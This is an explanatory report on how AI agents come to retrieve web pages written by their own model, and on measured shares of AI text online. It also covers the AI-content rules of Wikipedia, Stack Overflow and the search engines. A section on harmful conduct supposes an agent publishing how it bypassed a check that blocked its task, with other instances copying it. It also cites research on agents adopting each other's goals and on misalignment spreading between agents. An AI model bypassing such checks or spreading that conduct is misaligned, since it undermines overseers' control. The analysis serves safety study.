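# How AI agents come to retrieve web text written by their own model

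## How text written by a model returns to other copies of it

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that a company fixes during training. The company then runs many copies of the model side by side. People publish some of what these copies write, search engines store the pages, and other copies can later find those pages and use them in new answers. This cycle is the retrieval loop. *Spiral of Silence* (2024), an early simulation of the loop, repeatedly added model-written text to a collection of web documents and measured the performance of a system that searched the collection after each round.

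### Instances, agents and retrieval

Each running copy of a model is an instance. Two people using the same chatbot at the same moment are normally using two instances, which have identical weights but different contexts. The context is all the text the model is given to produce its next output: the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents that software has added. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so information about events after training can reach an instance only through its context.

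Some instances of a model run as agents, which do more than answer prompts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for a system that plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the code around the model, which builds the prompts, runs the tools and returns the results to the model. An agent with a search tool can read many pages during one task without a person choosing any of them. If it has permission to post, it can also add pages to the web.

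Web text enters the context through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Originally, software fetched relevant documents from a fixed collection and the model used them to answer. *Web Intellectual Property at Risk* (2025) describes models with web access as treating the entire internet as that collection. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, use "RAG" for any use of web search, including searches where the model itself decides when to search and which results to read. The system sends a query to a search engine, which searches its index, a stored copy of web pages, and returns the best matches. The harness then pastes their text into the context. In Druck and Smith's experiments, the model received a question and a numbered series of documents, and was told to answer from the documents and cite them by number. Such a context may not show who wrote each document, in which case an instance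 has only the wording as a clue that its own model wrote one.

### The loop in six steps

Suppose that an opened jar of pesto keeps for five days in the fridge, and that a certain model, when people ask about it, often answers three weeks. (The figures are invented.)

1. The model answers. A food blogger asks a chatbot how long the jar will last and gets "three weeks". Since the model draws its words at random, another instance might have given the right figure, and then there would be no error to pass on.

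2. Someone publishes the answer. The blogger has the chatbot expand it into an article and posts that. The loop ends here if the blogger reads the label on the jar first, or simply closes the chat, which is presumably what happens to most chatbot answers.

3. A crawler finds the page. Crawlers are programs that download pages for a search engine. Google explains in its guide to Search that no central registry of web pages exists, so its crawler discovers new ones mainly by following links from pages it has already visited, or from lists that site owners submit. A new blog to which nobody links may wait a long time. The crawler also leaves out pages behind a login and pages that the owner has closed to it in robots.txt, a small text file with instructions for crawlers. A faulty server can keep it out as well.

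4. The index stores the page. Google analyses the text, groups the page with others of similar content, and picks one page from each group as the version that may appear in results. The pesto article can drop out at this point because a near-copy represents the group, because its quality is low, or because a tag on the page forbids indexing. Google guarantees a place in the index to nobody, even to sites that follow all its rules.

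5. Another instance retrieves the page. A café owner puts the same question to the same chatbot. This instance runs a search, receives the blogger's article among the results and answers "three weeks", with a link. It might equally have answered without searching: Druck and Smith had to discard questions for which ChatGPT ran no web search. The article might also rank too low for the instance to see it, or share the context with better pages that give five days.

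6. The new answer goes online in turn. The café owner puts the figure into a storage guide on the café's website. A third instance may now find two pages that agree, although both go back to one answer. As in the second step, the loop stops if the café owner checks the figure or keeps it private.

A web page can also enter a model's context without a crawler or an index. According to OpenAI's page on its crawlers, ChatGPT may visit a web page directly when a user's question calls for it, and robots.txt rules may not apply to such visits because a person started them. A café owner could therefore bring the article into the context by pasting the blogger's link into the chat. Anthropic also has a separate program for such visits, but site owners can block it.

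### Three kinds of page

The blogger's article is an AI-written page, meaning that a language model produced all or most of its text. It is also a same-model page for the café owner's chatbot, because the model that wrote it is now retrieving it. It is not a same-model page for a rival company's chatbot, or for the café owner's chatbot if its maker has since replaced the model, because the text came from different weights.

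The narrowest kind is the self-authored reference, Druck and Smith's term in their experiments for an article that a model wrote from its own earlier answer to the question someone is now asking. The pesto article is a self-authored reference when the café owner asks about opened pesto. If the café owner had asked for a pasta recipe and received the same article, it would have been a same-model page but not a self-authored reference.

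These kinds of text can have very different effects. Druck and Smith took questions that compare named things, such as the best Twitch streamers, and collected the pages that ChatGPT had cited in reply. They then replaced one of those pages with a self-authored article and had the model answer again. The citation rate was 38.9% for self-authored articles and 9.4% for other AI-written pages, which was close to the 7.4% for human-written pages. Applying the 38.9% figure to AI-written pages in general would overstate how often they are cited by about fourfold.

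Nobody can sort pages this finely outside the laboratory. Druck and Smith used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to separate AI-written pages from human ones, but they could not identify which of the pages already on the web were written by the model reading them. Their 9.4% group may well contain some of these pages. Surveys of the live web therefore mostly provide evidence about AI-written text in general, and evidence about a model reading its own text comes mostly from experiments in which the researchers produced the pages themselves.

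All three definitions exclude the case in which the blogger reads "three weeks" in the chat and writes the article by hand. Druck and Smith point out that a detector would not flag such a page, although its substance is still the model's answer. A count of AI-written pages will therefore miss model answers that reach the web through human-written pages.

### Retraining and direct messages

The blogger's article could also reach a later model through its training data. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes this as a self-consuming loop, in which models recycle their own interpretations and may lose variety over time. This training loop changes the later model's weights, so it affects every instance of that model, whether or not the instance searches, while retrieval changes only one context.

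The companies partly separate training from retrieval. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one crawler for search and another for training data. Google lets a site refuse to have its content used to train Google's model Gemini without affecting the site's place in Search. A site owner can therefore keep text out of training while leaving it available for retrieval. But the separation is more in what sites permit than in how the text is collected. If a site admits both of OpenAI's crawlers, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes.

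Agents can also influence one another by exchanging messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents, mostly instances of one internal research model, that influenced each other's conduct and adopted each other's goals through a shared message board. Those agents wrote for one another and knew where to find the messages. In the retrieval loop, the writer need not have any reader in mind, and a search engine selects which pages to return for a query. The loop operates in what Reid and colleagues call an open environment, where agents work through public infrastructure that no central authority governs. The blogger, the search engine's operator and the chatbot's maker each control one part of the text's route from one copy of the model to another.

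### Why a shared error does not prove a loop

The café owner's instance could have answered "three weeks" without seeing the blog. It has the same weights as the blogger's instance, so an error that was likely in one conversation is likely in the other. The user may not be able to tell whether the answer came from the blog or from the model's weights. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* notes that a model that relies on a search engine may not clearly indicate that its answer came from there.

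Researchers call the general problem algorithmic monoculture, which Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the example of a person who applies for a loan at several banks. If all the banks use the same model, a mistaken refusal at the first is likely to recur at the others, even if the banks never communicate, so applying elsewhere helps much less than it should.

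If a model gets one question in ten wrong, two instances of it would both fail on about one question in a hundred if their errors were independent, but on one in ten if they always missed the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes errors under a shared model as perfectly correlated, which corresponds to the second case. That is a limiting case for text that a model samples at random. Druck and Smith got ten different answers when they asked GPT-5.2 the Twitch question ten times with the same documents. Instances share the probability of an error, which can be anything from slight to near certain.

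Copies of a model can also agree before they retrieve any text the model wrote. In Druck and Smith's experiments, all ten responses matched on roughly 2% to 32% of the questions, depending on the set-up, before the first self-authored article was added. Those instances had the same weights and were reading the same documents, and some of the questions may have had a settled answer. Even a match between different companies' models is weak evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that agreement is excessive only relative to some baseline for what independent answers would look like, and that the choice of models and questions affects that baseline.

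A better test would be to ask many instances the pesto question with the blogger's article among the search results, and ask many others with the same results minus the article. If "three weeks" turned up more often with the article present, the article made a difference, but if it turned up equally often in both groups, the weights or the remaining pages would be enough to explain it. Druck and Smith ran a control of this sort. When they added no self-authored articles, the answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling and did not converge.

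### From wrong facts to harmful conduct

For AI safety, the question is whether behavior can spread in the same way as a factual error, such as a wrong storage time for pesto. For instance, an agent might publish an account of how it bypassed a check that was keeping it from finishing a task. Other instances of the model, searching for help with similar tasks, might retrieve the account, do the same and publish accounts of their own. This is more worrying than it would be among unrelated systems because the instances share weights, so a text that influences one has a fair chance of influencing the others.

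Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, distinguishes two ways a harmful trait can multiply. Whole agents can copy themselves, principles included, or the trait can spread as a meme, a snippet of an idea that passes from agent to agent while the number of agents stays the same. The retrieval loop could only work in the second way. Chassang considers the meme approach promising but models the copying of whole agents, because memes would complicate the analysis.

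There is some evidence that interaction can shift agents' behaviour without retraining. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents drifted toward anti-social behaviour over repeated three-player games. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) looks at how accumulated context can sustain unsafe behaviour while the weights stay fixed. It distinguishes how this behaviour arises, how it spreads, and whether an agent that encounters it rejects or corrects it. Its experiments give agents constructed fragments of harmful activity and test whether they continue it, leaving spread through a whole network for later work. Neither setup involves web search, where a harmful page would first have to be crawled, indexed and ranked highly enough to be found, and where the instance that finds it would usually be searching for something else.

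## How much of the web is written by AI

The reach of the retrieval loop depends first on how many AI-written pages are on the web. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Measured shares are much lower, ranging from about 10% to about 50%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. Some looked only at new pages, others at pages of any age, and several included text that a person wrote and an AI edited. None of the studies tried to establish which model wrote a page, so the figures cover AI-written text in general.

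The researchers relied on detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a language model produced it. The company Pangram trains its detectors on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, a free detector, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models and needs no labelled examples. Both kinds miss some AI text and flag some human text by mistake.

### New pages

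Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled archived web pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the oldest stored copy of each page, kept only English text, and ran the longest paragraph through Pangram's commercial detector if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from practically none before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The 35% includes human writing with some AI involvement, so the detector classed a smaller share as mostly AI-written.

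The marketing agency Graphite found a higher share in a narrower group of pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles dated between January 2020 and March 2026, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of roughly monthly web snapshots. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, counting an article as primarily AI-generated, broadly speaking, if the detector attributed most of it to AI. The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two. It then levelled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. The sample leaves out shop pages, home pages and forums. It concentrates on the kind of page that companies mass-produce to attract search traffic, which is probably one reason its figure exceeds 35%.

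For a third estimate, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center examined 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026 (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. Pew describes this as broadly in line with the Internet Archive result, but the match is weaker support than it appears, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. The figure therefore rests on at most 1,500 pages, which are not a random subset of the web. It also covers everything published since November 2022, whereas Dolezal and colleagues' 35% describes pages that were new in mid-2025.

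### All pages, and the errors of detectors

When Bestvater and colleagues included pages of every age from the same July 2026 sample, the share fell to 9.6%, The National reports. Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. This lower figure is closer to the share of AI-written pages among those a search engine can index. Changes in publishing show up in the share of new pages.

Pew's 10% is the proportion of pages that the detector flagged, which can differ from the proportion that contain AI text. Two rates describe the detector's errors. The true-positive rate is the fraction of AI pages that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake. The observed share is the sum of the correct flags and the mistaken ones:

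observed share = true share × true-positive rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 pages, with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a true-positive rate of 69%. (These rates are illustrative and are not Pew's.) The true share of AI pages is then (10 − 0.5) / (69 − 0.5), or about 14%. The detector catches about 960 of the roughly 1,390 AI pages and misses 430, while wrongly flagging about 40 human pages. Because the misses outnumber the false alarms, the observed share of 10% is too low. If the false-positive rate were 4.5% instead, the true share would be about 8.5%, and the observed share would be too high.

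Small errors in these rates therefore matter, and a rate measured on one kind of text may not hold on another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set Pangram's free detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of the human-written English texts in a test collection. It flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, when the web held very little AI text, and 28.5% of old pages that combined English with another language. At the 28.5% rate, the formula would turn an observed 10% into a negative share.

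To address this problem, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They scored every page with Open Pangram and also used Binoculars on pages with English text. They took false-positive rates from the 30 snapshots before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake, and true-positive rates from collections of known AI text. They then used a statistical model to estimate the true share of AI text for each combination of language, text length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links, and weighted each group by its number of pages in the archive.

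The researchers estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimate was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages without any English. The non-English estimate is less certain, because Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI text in the non-English test collection, and that text came from models of around 2023. The narrow interval around the overall estimate also depends on the researchers' prior assumptions about how much less AI text the detectors might catch on the live web than in the test collections, because nobody has a labelled sample of recent web pages to measure the difference.

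The 32.8% is more than three times Pew's 10%, although both teams used Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl, only a month apart. Correcting Pew's figure for detector errors raises it only from 9.6% to about 12%, assuming a false-positive rate of 1%, about what Pew saw on pages from before ChatGPT, and the true-positive rate of 72% that Visokay and colleagues measured on one test collection.

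The remaining difference probably has to do with which pages and text the two teams used. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text after removing menus and similar material, which excluded about two-fifths of the pages in the archive. In their estimates, long pages had about twice the AI share of short ones. Pew sampled English pages more generally and used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which usually still contain menus and footers. The teams also used different cut-offs for the detector. Pew's flagged about 1% of old pages and the other team's flagged 4.5%, so Pew probably flagged less of the lightly edited text. It is unclear how much each difference contributes. For English pages with a substantial amount of text, a third seems the better estimate if AI editing counts, but it would be too high for pages that a model mostly wrote.

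### A plateau and an acceleration

Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. In Graphite's data, the AI-written share of new articles stopped growing at about the time this rise sped up.

The AI-written share of all pages can keep rising after the share among new pages levels off, because new pages keep replacing old ones. But the rise should eventually slow. In a made-up example where a quarter of all pages are replaced each year and half of the new ones are AI-written, a share of 10% would rise by 10 points in the following year, while a share of 30% would rise by only 5. The acceleration therefore suggests that AI text is still becoming more common outside the articles Graphite counted, perhaps on the pages of small businesses or through AI editing of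 articles that remain mostly human-written.

The plateau may also be partly an artefact, because newer models may write text that detectors miss. Graphite tested this by having GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each. No detector missed more than 5% of any model's articles, so a large artefact is unlikely. But Graphite did not test AI drafts that people had rewritten, and a shift towards such articles could hide some growth. Graphite itself hypothesises that publishers held back after finding that AI-generated articles do poorly in search.

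### Poorly connected domains

Visokay and colleagues also examined where on the web AI text appears. They ranked domains by PageRank, a score based on links, in which links from widely linked domains count for more. They then divided the domains into six tiers. The two least connected tiers hold 99% of all domains, including the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor. The most connected tier includes Vimeo, Yahoo and the Internet Archive.

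The two least connected tiers account for 78.8% of the increase in AI text between December 2021 and August 2026. They also hold 70.5% of the pages, so they would have supplied most of the increase even if AI text had spread evenly. In August 2026, the estimated share of AI text was 27.5% in the least connected tier and 11.6% in the most connected one. Differences in language, page length and type of domain explain very little of this gap. The share was about 6% on .edu and .gov domains and 29.5% on .com domains.

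This means a count of pages probably overstates how often anyone comes across AI text. Over the whole study period, the most connected tier held 4.2% of the pages but 30.2% of the total PageRank, so a surfer who followed links at random would see AI text less often than the 24% figure suggests. But people and AI agents mostly arrive through search, and a search engine can return an obscure page if it fits the query well.

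### Pages that a search returns

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) measured more directly what searchers encounter. They ran Binoculars on 15 pages from each site and fed the spread of scores into a second classifier, which decided whether the site was mostly AI text. Pooling the pages cancels out many of the detector's mistakes, and the method mislabelled only 0.12% of human-written sites in their tests. They applied it to a sample from Common Crawl and to sites in Bing's top 20 results for 10,000 how-to questions between February and August 2025.

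He and Govindan found that 13.6% of the sites they could classify in Bing's results were mostly AI-written. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results led to such a site. Graphite, however, reports from separate research that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. The two findings concern different search systems, and He and Govindan counted sites while Graphite counted articles.

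The AI-written share of sites can differ greatly from the AI-written share of pages, because AI makes it easy to fill a site with posts. He and Govindan found 18 sites on recipes, home and lifestyle that collect advertising money through the same account and together hold more than 290,000 posts. Each site covers one narrow keyword, such as eggs, and attributes all its articles to a single fictitious author. Old web addresses can also host AI writing. About two-thirds of the mostly AI-written sites in Bing's results had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. For example, CGS.org once belonged to a non-profit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

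He and Govindan classed 25.0% of sites as mostly AI-written among those that first appeared in the Common Crawl sample in the first half of 2025, and 20.9% among those that first appeared between January and July 2026. They suspect that the share fell because newer models evade the detector, although the 2026 group was also small. When they built 67 new sites with the website builder Wix in September 2026, their method recognised none of them as AI-written, but it recognised all of them when it used Pangram's commercial detector. The correction formula cannot fix this problem. If a detector flags AI text no more often than human text, the formula's denominator is zero and the observed share gives no information about the true share. He and Govindan therefore treat all their shares as lower bounds.

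### Accuracy and diversity

Dolezal and colleagues examined whether AI-written pages make search results worse, which can't be determined from the number of such pages alone. They checked whether certain features of the text in their monthly samples changed as the AI share rose.

The researchers found that pages became more alike in meaning as the AI share rose (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004). They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared pairs of texts on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity was 0.070 among AI-generated or AI-assisted sites, 33% higher than the 0.053 among human-written sites. Both values are close to zero, so two randomly chosen pages still have little in common, as expected in a sample that covers every subject. The comparison does not measure how similar AI-written answers to the same question are, which would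 matter more for retrieval.

The tone also became more positive, with average scores of 0.70 for AI text and 0.34 for human text. Some of this difference may come from the kinds of site that use AI. In He and Govindan's Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9% of the others, and pages that sell things tend to have a positive tone whether a person or an AI writes them. Individual writing styles did not become significantly more uniform, although 83% of the Americans surveyed by Dolezal and colleagues believed individual styles were disappearing. The test of style was crude, since it compared which three-character sequences two texts shared.

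To test accuracy, the researchers had a language model extract up to five checkable claims from each page and asked 50 people to verify them against other sources. The proportion of false claims did not rise with the AI share (a correlation of −0.19, p = 0.27). But each person checked claims from only five articles. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* puts the total at roughly 250 sites, fewer than eight per month of the study. A test this small could easily miss a moderate rise in errors. Dolezal also pointed out that the test covered only verifiably false statements, and that AI could still be adding claims that nobody can check.

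## Rules on AI-written text at Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and search engines

An AI-written answer is more likely to reach another instance of the model that wrote it if it is posted on a well-known site than on a new blog. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, forbid contributors from having a language model write for them. Google and Bing accept text produced by any method, but act against pages that offer readers little and exist mainly to attract search traffic. None of these rules depends on which model wrote a page, so the evidence about them covers AI-written text in general, not specifically pages that an agent's own model wrote.

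### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT-generated answers on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) reports that the moderators gave accuracy as their reason. The answers read well but were often wrong, and they arrived faster than volunteers could check them.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) later examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 of the site's questions and found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information. Participants in a user study overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time, partly because of the polished language. Stack Overflow relies on users' votes to sort good answers from bad, and these results suggest that voters would have missed many of the errors. Models have improved greatly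 since 2023, so the 52% figure is a poor guide to current ones.

Enforcing the ban soon caused a dispute. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how moderators across Stack Exchange, the network to which Stack Overflow belongs, used their own judgement and detectors to find AI text, then removed it and suspended some of the users. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop relying on detectors, and many moderators went on strike from June to August. A detector's false alarm can get an honest user suspended, but without detectors moderators must either delete answers on judgement alone or leave doubtful ones up.

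The ban is still in force as of 29 July 2026 and now covers more than ChatGPT's answers. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) forbids all use of generative AI in posts, including having a model reword an answer the user wrote. Stack Overflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, a help page from November 2025, requires posts to be the user's own work or a summary of properly referenced work by others. Moderators will probably delete an AI-written post, and its author then loses the reputation points it earned. Repeat offenders risk suspension.

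Other sites in the network can choose a weaker rule. Ma and colleagues counted 18 communities that had announced bans by April 2023. In early 2024, Stack Exchange proposed a minimum rule that users must cite AI-generated answers, and let each site request a ban instead. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes the company's own test of AI-generated answers, using an "Answer Assistant" meant to reduce the number of unanswered questions.

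### Wikipedia

English Wikipedia's volunteer editors tightened their rules in stages. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete AI-written articles without the usual week of discussion if there are clear signs that nobody reviewed the text. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* mentions signs such as leftover chatbot phrases ("Up to my last training update") and citations to papers that do not exist or are unrelated to the subject. An author who deletes the phrases and finds plausible references can avoid speedy deletion.

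Under a Wikipedia guideline of 24 November 2025, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes in full, editors were not to use language models to generate new articles from scratch. The guideline did not mention model-written additions to existing articles. Many editors regarded it as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Editors replaced it on 20 March 2026. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that editors had been overwhelmed by reports about language models.

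The 22 March 2026 version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. The first lets editors ask a model to refine their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Within days, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a narrower wording that allowed only "basic copyedits". The second exception lets editors use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* adds that they must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, and must check the original article's sources.

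Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar ban in May 2026, with exceptions for proofreading and translation (InternetUA, *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ*, 2026). Some other editions have long relied on automatically generated text, much of it older than ChatGPT. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that more than half of the articles in both the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions were generated automatically, and that one user generated more than a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition.

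English Wikipedia also has a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content that is already on the site. As of 23 June 2026, it lets editors undo a series of edits by a user known to use AI without reviewing each one. The user must be blocked for AI use, be inactive or have agreed to the clean-up, or other editors must have agreed on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate. The edits must also fit the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. If the user is an article's only significant author, editors can tag it for deletion, and an administrator may delete it once the tag has stood for five days. Anyone can restore the text after checking it against its sources, so the checking falls to whoever wants to keep the text rather than to the volunteers who clean up.

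### How volunteers identify AI text

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia editors founded in 2023, coordinates much of the search for AI text. 林 (2026) outlines the group's method in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. Volunteers start from suspicious phrases or formatting, then check whether the cited sources support the sentences. They also check the edit history to see who added the text and what else that person has written. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, an AI-written passage cited real but off-topic German and French sources. The French one was about a different organism. Software helps with the first step. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's editing window has warned users who paste in text that carries a chatbot's metadata.

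Checking citations is useful even when a model has its facts right. Wiki Education helps university classes edit Wikipedia, and its *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) recounts a panel it held. Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, said current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had found such a failure in every student text that the AI detector Pangram flagged. He did not say how often unflagged texts fail the same check, and students also make citation errors without AI.

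Wiki Education ran the detector Pangram on years of old student work, and Pangram flagged nothing from before ChatGPT. This suggests that it rarely raises false alarms on this kind of writing, but does not show how much AI text it misses. 林 reports that editors do not accept even a very high detector score as enough for speedy deletion. Visokay and colleagues likewise argue that a score is a noisy measurement and should not be used as a label. Their correction for detector errors would not help an administrator decide about individual pages.

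Human judges also make mistakes. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models judged correctly about 90% of the time whether an article was AI-generated. Even at that accuracy, many of their tags will be wrong when AI articles are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written, roughly the proportion that *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) found among new English articles in August 2024. Judges who are right about 90% of each kind would tag 45 AI-written articles and 95 human-written ones, so about two-thirds of their tags would be wrong. Volunteers should do better than this because they start with articles that look suspicious and check the sources. The March 2026 guideline also requires more than stylistic evidence to justify sanctions, which protects people whose natural style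 resembles a model's.

### Google and Bing

Google has never banned AI-written text as such. Sullivan and Nelson (2023), writing for Google's search quality team, said that AI content breaks the company's rules only if it is made primarily to manipulate search rankings. They noted that publishers have long used automation.

Google added its policy on "scaled content abuse" a year later. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google describes it as extending an older policy on automatically generated content, so that the company can act whether software, people or both produced the pages. As of 24 November 2026, Google defines the abuse as generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". Its examples include using generative AI to make many pages that add no value, and spreading pages over several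 sites to hide how many there are. A separate rule covers buying an expired domain and filling it with low-value content to exploit its ranking. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results. In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to the AI-generated answers in Search, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

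Google also pays people to grade search results, which helps it evaluate its ranking systems but does not directly set any page's position. In advice to site owners, Google points to two sections of its instructions for these raters, on scaled content abuse and on pages whose main content shows little effort, originality or added value. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* describes an update with 14 entries on generative AI. Most were negative, and many warned about mass production or paraphrasing. Raters therefore have to judge how much effort went into a page, which is hard when AI text is well written.

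Bing's rules have moved closer to Google's. Its guidelines once told site owners to avoid automatically generated content, as Search Engine Journal reported at the time. Microsoft rewrote the guidelines in February 2026, and *Bing Just Made GEO an Official Part of Its Webmaster Guidelines*, from the marketing site WrittenlyHub, reports that the blanket warning about AI-generated content is gone. Spam can still lead to demotion or removal from the index. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* notes that the guidelines now also cover Microsoft's assistant Copilot and the search results that Bing supplies to other AI systems.

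Microsoft has stricter rules for its own news portal. Its *MSN AI content policy* requires human input and review for AI content, and a byline naming the person accountable for it. MSN can enforce these requirements through its agreements with publishers, but a search engine could hardly impose them on the whole web.

### What each kind of rule lets through

Wikipedia and Stack Overflow both regulate who chose the words. The blogger's pesto article would break Wikipedia's rule because a model wrote it, even if its figure of three weeks were right. If the blogger read the answer in the chat and wrote it up by hand, the ban on AI writing would no longer apply, although other editors could still ask for a source. Stack Overflow also bans rewording by a model, so a programmer who works out a solution and has a model tidy the English breaks the rule.

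Google's spam policy would probably not affect the pesto article, because it is a single page that the blogger published to help readers, and an honest mistake is not spam. But if a company published thousands of storage guides just to attract search traffic, Google could remove them even if people had written every word. Such rules limit the volume of poor pages but are much less useful against one plausible page that contains an error. They can also allow large AI-written sites that readers may find useful. Search Engine Roundtable reported in November 2025 that Google and Bing were indexing Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia.

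Another gap in Wikipedia's ban is that it covers the text of articles but not the pages they cite. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references and footnotes lead to 2,187 French-language news sites that the publication Next had identified as largely AI-generated. An editor who checks such a reference may well find that the page supports the sentence. Volunteers planned to clean up references to 31 of these sites in December 2026, one site a day. At that rate, the whole list would take about six years.

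Conventional newspapers also publish AI text, which Wikipedia's editors might cite without knowing that it is AI-generated. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector Pangram classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher shares at smaller, local papers. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed AI use.

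### Evidence on enforcement

Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reports that the company's March 2024 changes cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, more than the 40% it had expected. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* describes widespread manual penalties that month for sites with excessive AI-generated and low-grade content. The 45% does not measure how much AI text was removed from results, because low-quality content includes human writing and excludes AI writing that Google considers good.

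On sites that ban AI writing, a count of removals would leave out whatever moderators missed, so estimates of how much remains are more informative, though hard to compare. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) collects earlier estimates of the AI-written share: roughly 40% for Medium and Quora, around 2.5% for Reddit posts up to July 2024, and over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's low figure predates the rules of 2025 and 2026, so they cannot explain it. Careful volunteers may be part of the reason, but the sites also attract different writers, and the studies used different detectors.

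Liu studied 3.8 million answers from 2019 to March 2024 on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow, and counted 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure". From the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than expected from their earlier trend. For comparison, Liu drew up 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been about as frequent, and none rose by more than about 7%. Some AI text therefore very probably got onto the network while many of its sites had rules against it.

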